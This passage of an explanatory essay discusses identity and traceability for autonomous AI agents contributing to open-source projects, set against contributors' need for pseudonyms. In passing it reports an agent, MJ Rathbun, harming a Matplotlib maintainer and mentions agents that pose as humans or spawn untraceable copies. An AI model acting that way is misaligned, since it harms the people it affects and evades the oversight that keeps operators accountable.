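A model provider may know the name of an agent's operator from a payment card. But each of MJ Rathbun's providers saw only part of the agent's work, and a maintainer harmed by the agent wouldn't know which provider to ask.

An identifier tied to the agent rather than the model avoids most of this problem, because it stays the same when the operator changes providers and is visible to GitHub on every action. The workshop's profile would also include an "agent bill of materials", a list of the agent's components and the models it uses. In the Matplotlib case, investigators could have used the list to find out which companies might hold a record of the night of the attack, but not which model was running at the time.

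When one agent starts another, the new agent also needs to be traceable. Chan and colleagues suggest that its identifier could point back to the agent that created it. Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to keep track of agents that people copy or merge, including some that exist for only 20 milliseconds. A maintainer doesn't need a complete record of how the agents are related, as long as they can all be traced to the same operator.

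### Contributors who need a pseudonym

Many people contribute to open-source projects under an invented name. They may want to avoid harassment, keep a hobby separate from their job, or work on privacy software that their government dislikes. Others are young and don't want an early mistake linked to their real name.

Supporters of agent identifiers can answer that only agents would need one. People who write their own code could still contribute under a pseudonym, and an operator who registered an agent would stay anonymous to the public unless the agent caused harm. For operators, this is a reasonable compromise between privacy and responsibility, and it protects them better than a rule that every agent must display its owner's name.

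The conflict begins when GitHub tries to catch agents that pose as people. Since it can't reliably recognise them, it would have to ask every new contributor to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues mention this burden as a drawback of identity systems. A registry could confirm that a real person was behind an account without telling GitHub who it was, but the registry itself would have a record of their identity. Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach could make these records public and that a legal investigation could give a government access to them. A developer hiding from the authorities can't rely on a registry that has to obey those authorities' courts.

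Proof that a person opened an account has the same weakness as vouching, since that person can later connect an agent to it. Checking everyone would therefore take away some contributors' protection and still miss many unattended agents. For most open-source projects, the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, because an unidentified agent usually wastes only an hour of review.

Projects can ask contributors for a track record instead of a legal name. Srinivasan describes CAIP-122, a protocol that lets an agent prove on each visit that it controls the same cryptographic key, so it can build a reputation across services. A pseudonymous person could do the same, or ask an existing contributor to vouch for them. Newcomers would start with no reputation. A maintainer harmed by a contributor with a good reputation would still have nobody to sue, but projects that accept pseudonymous contributors already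 take that risk.
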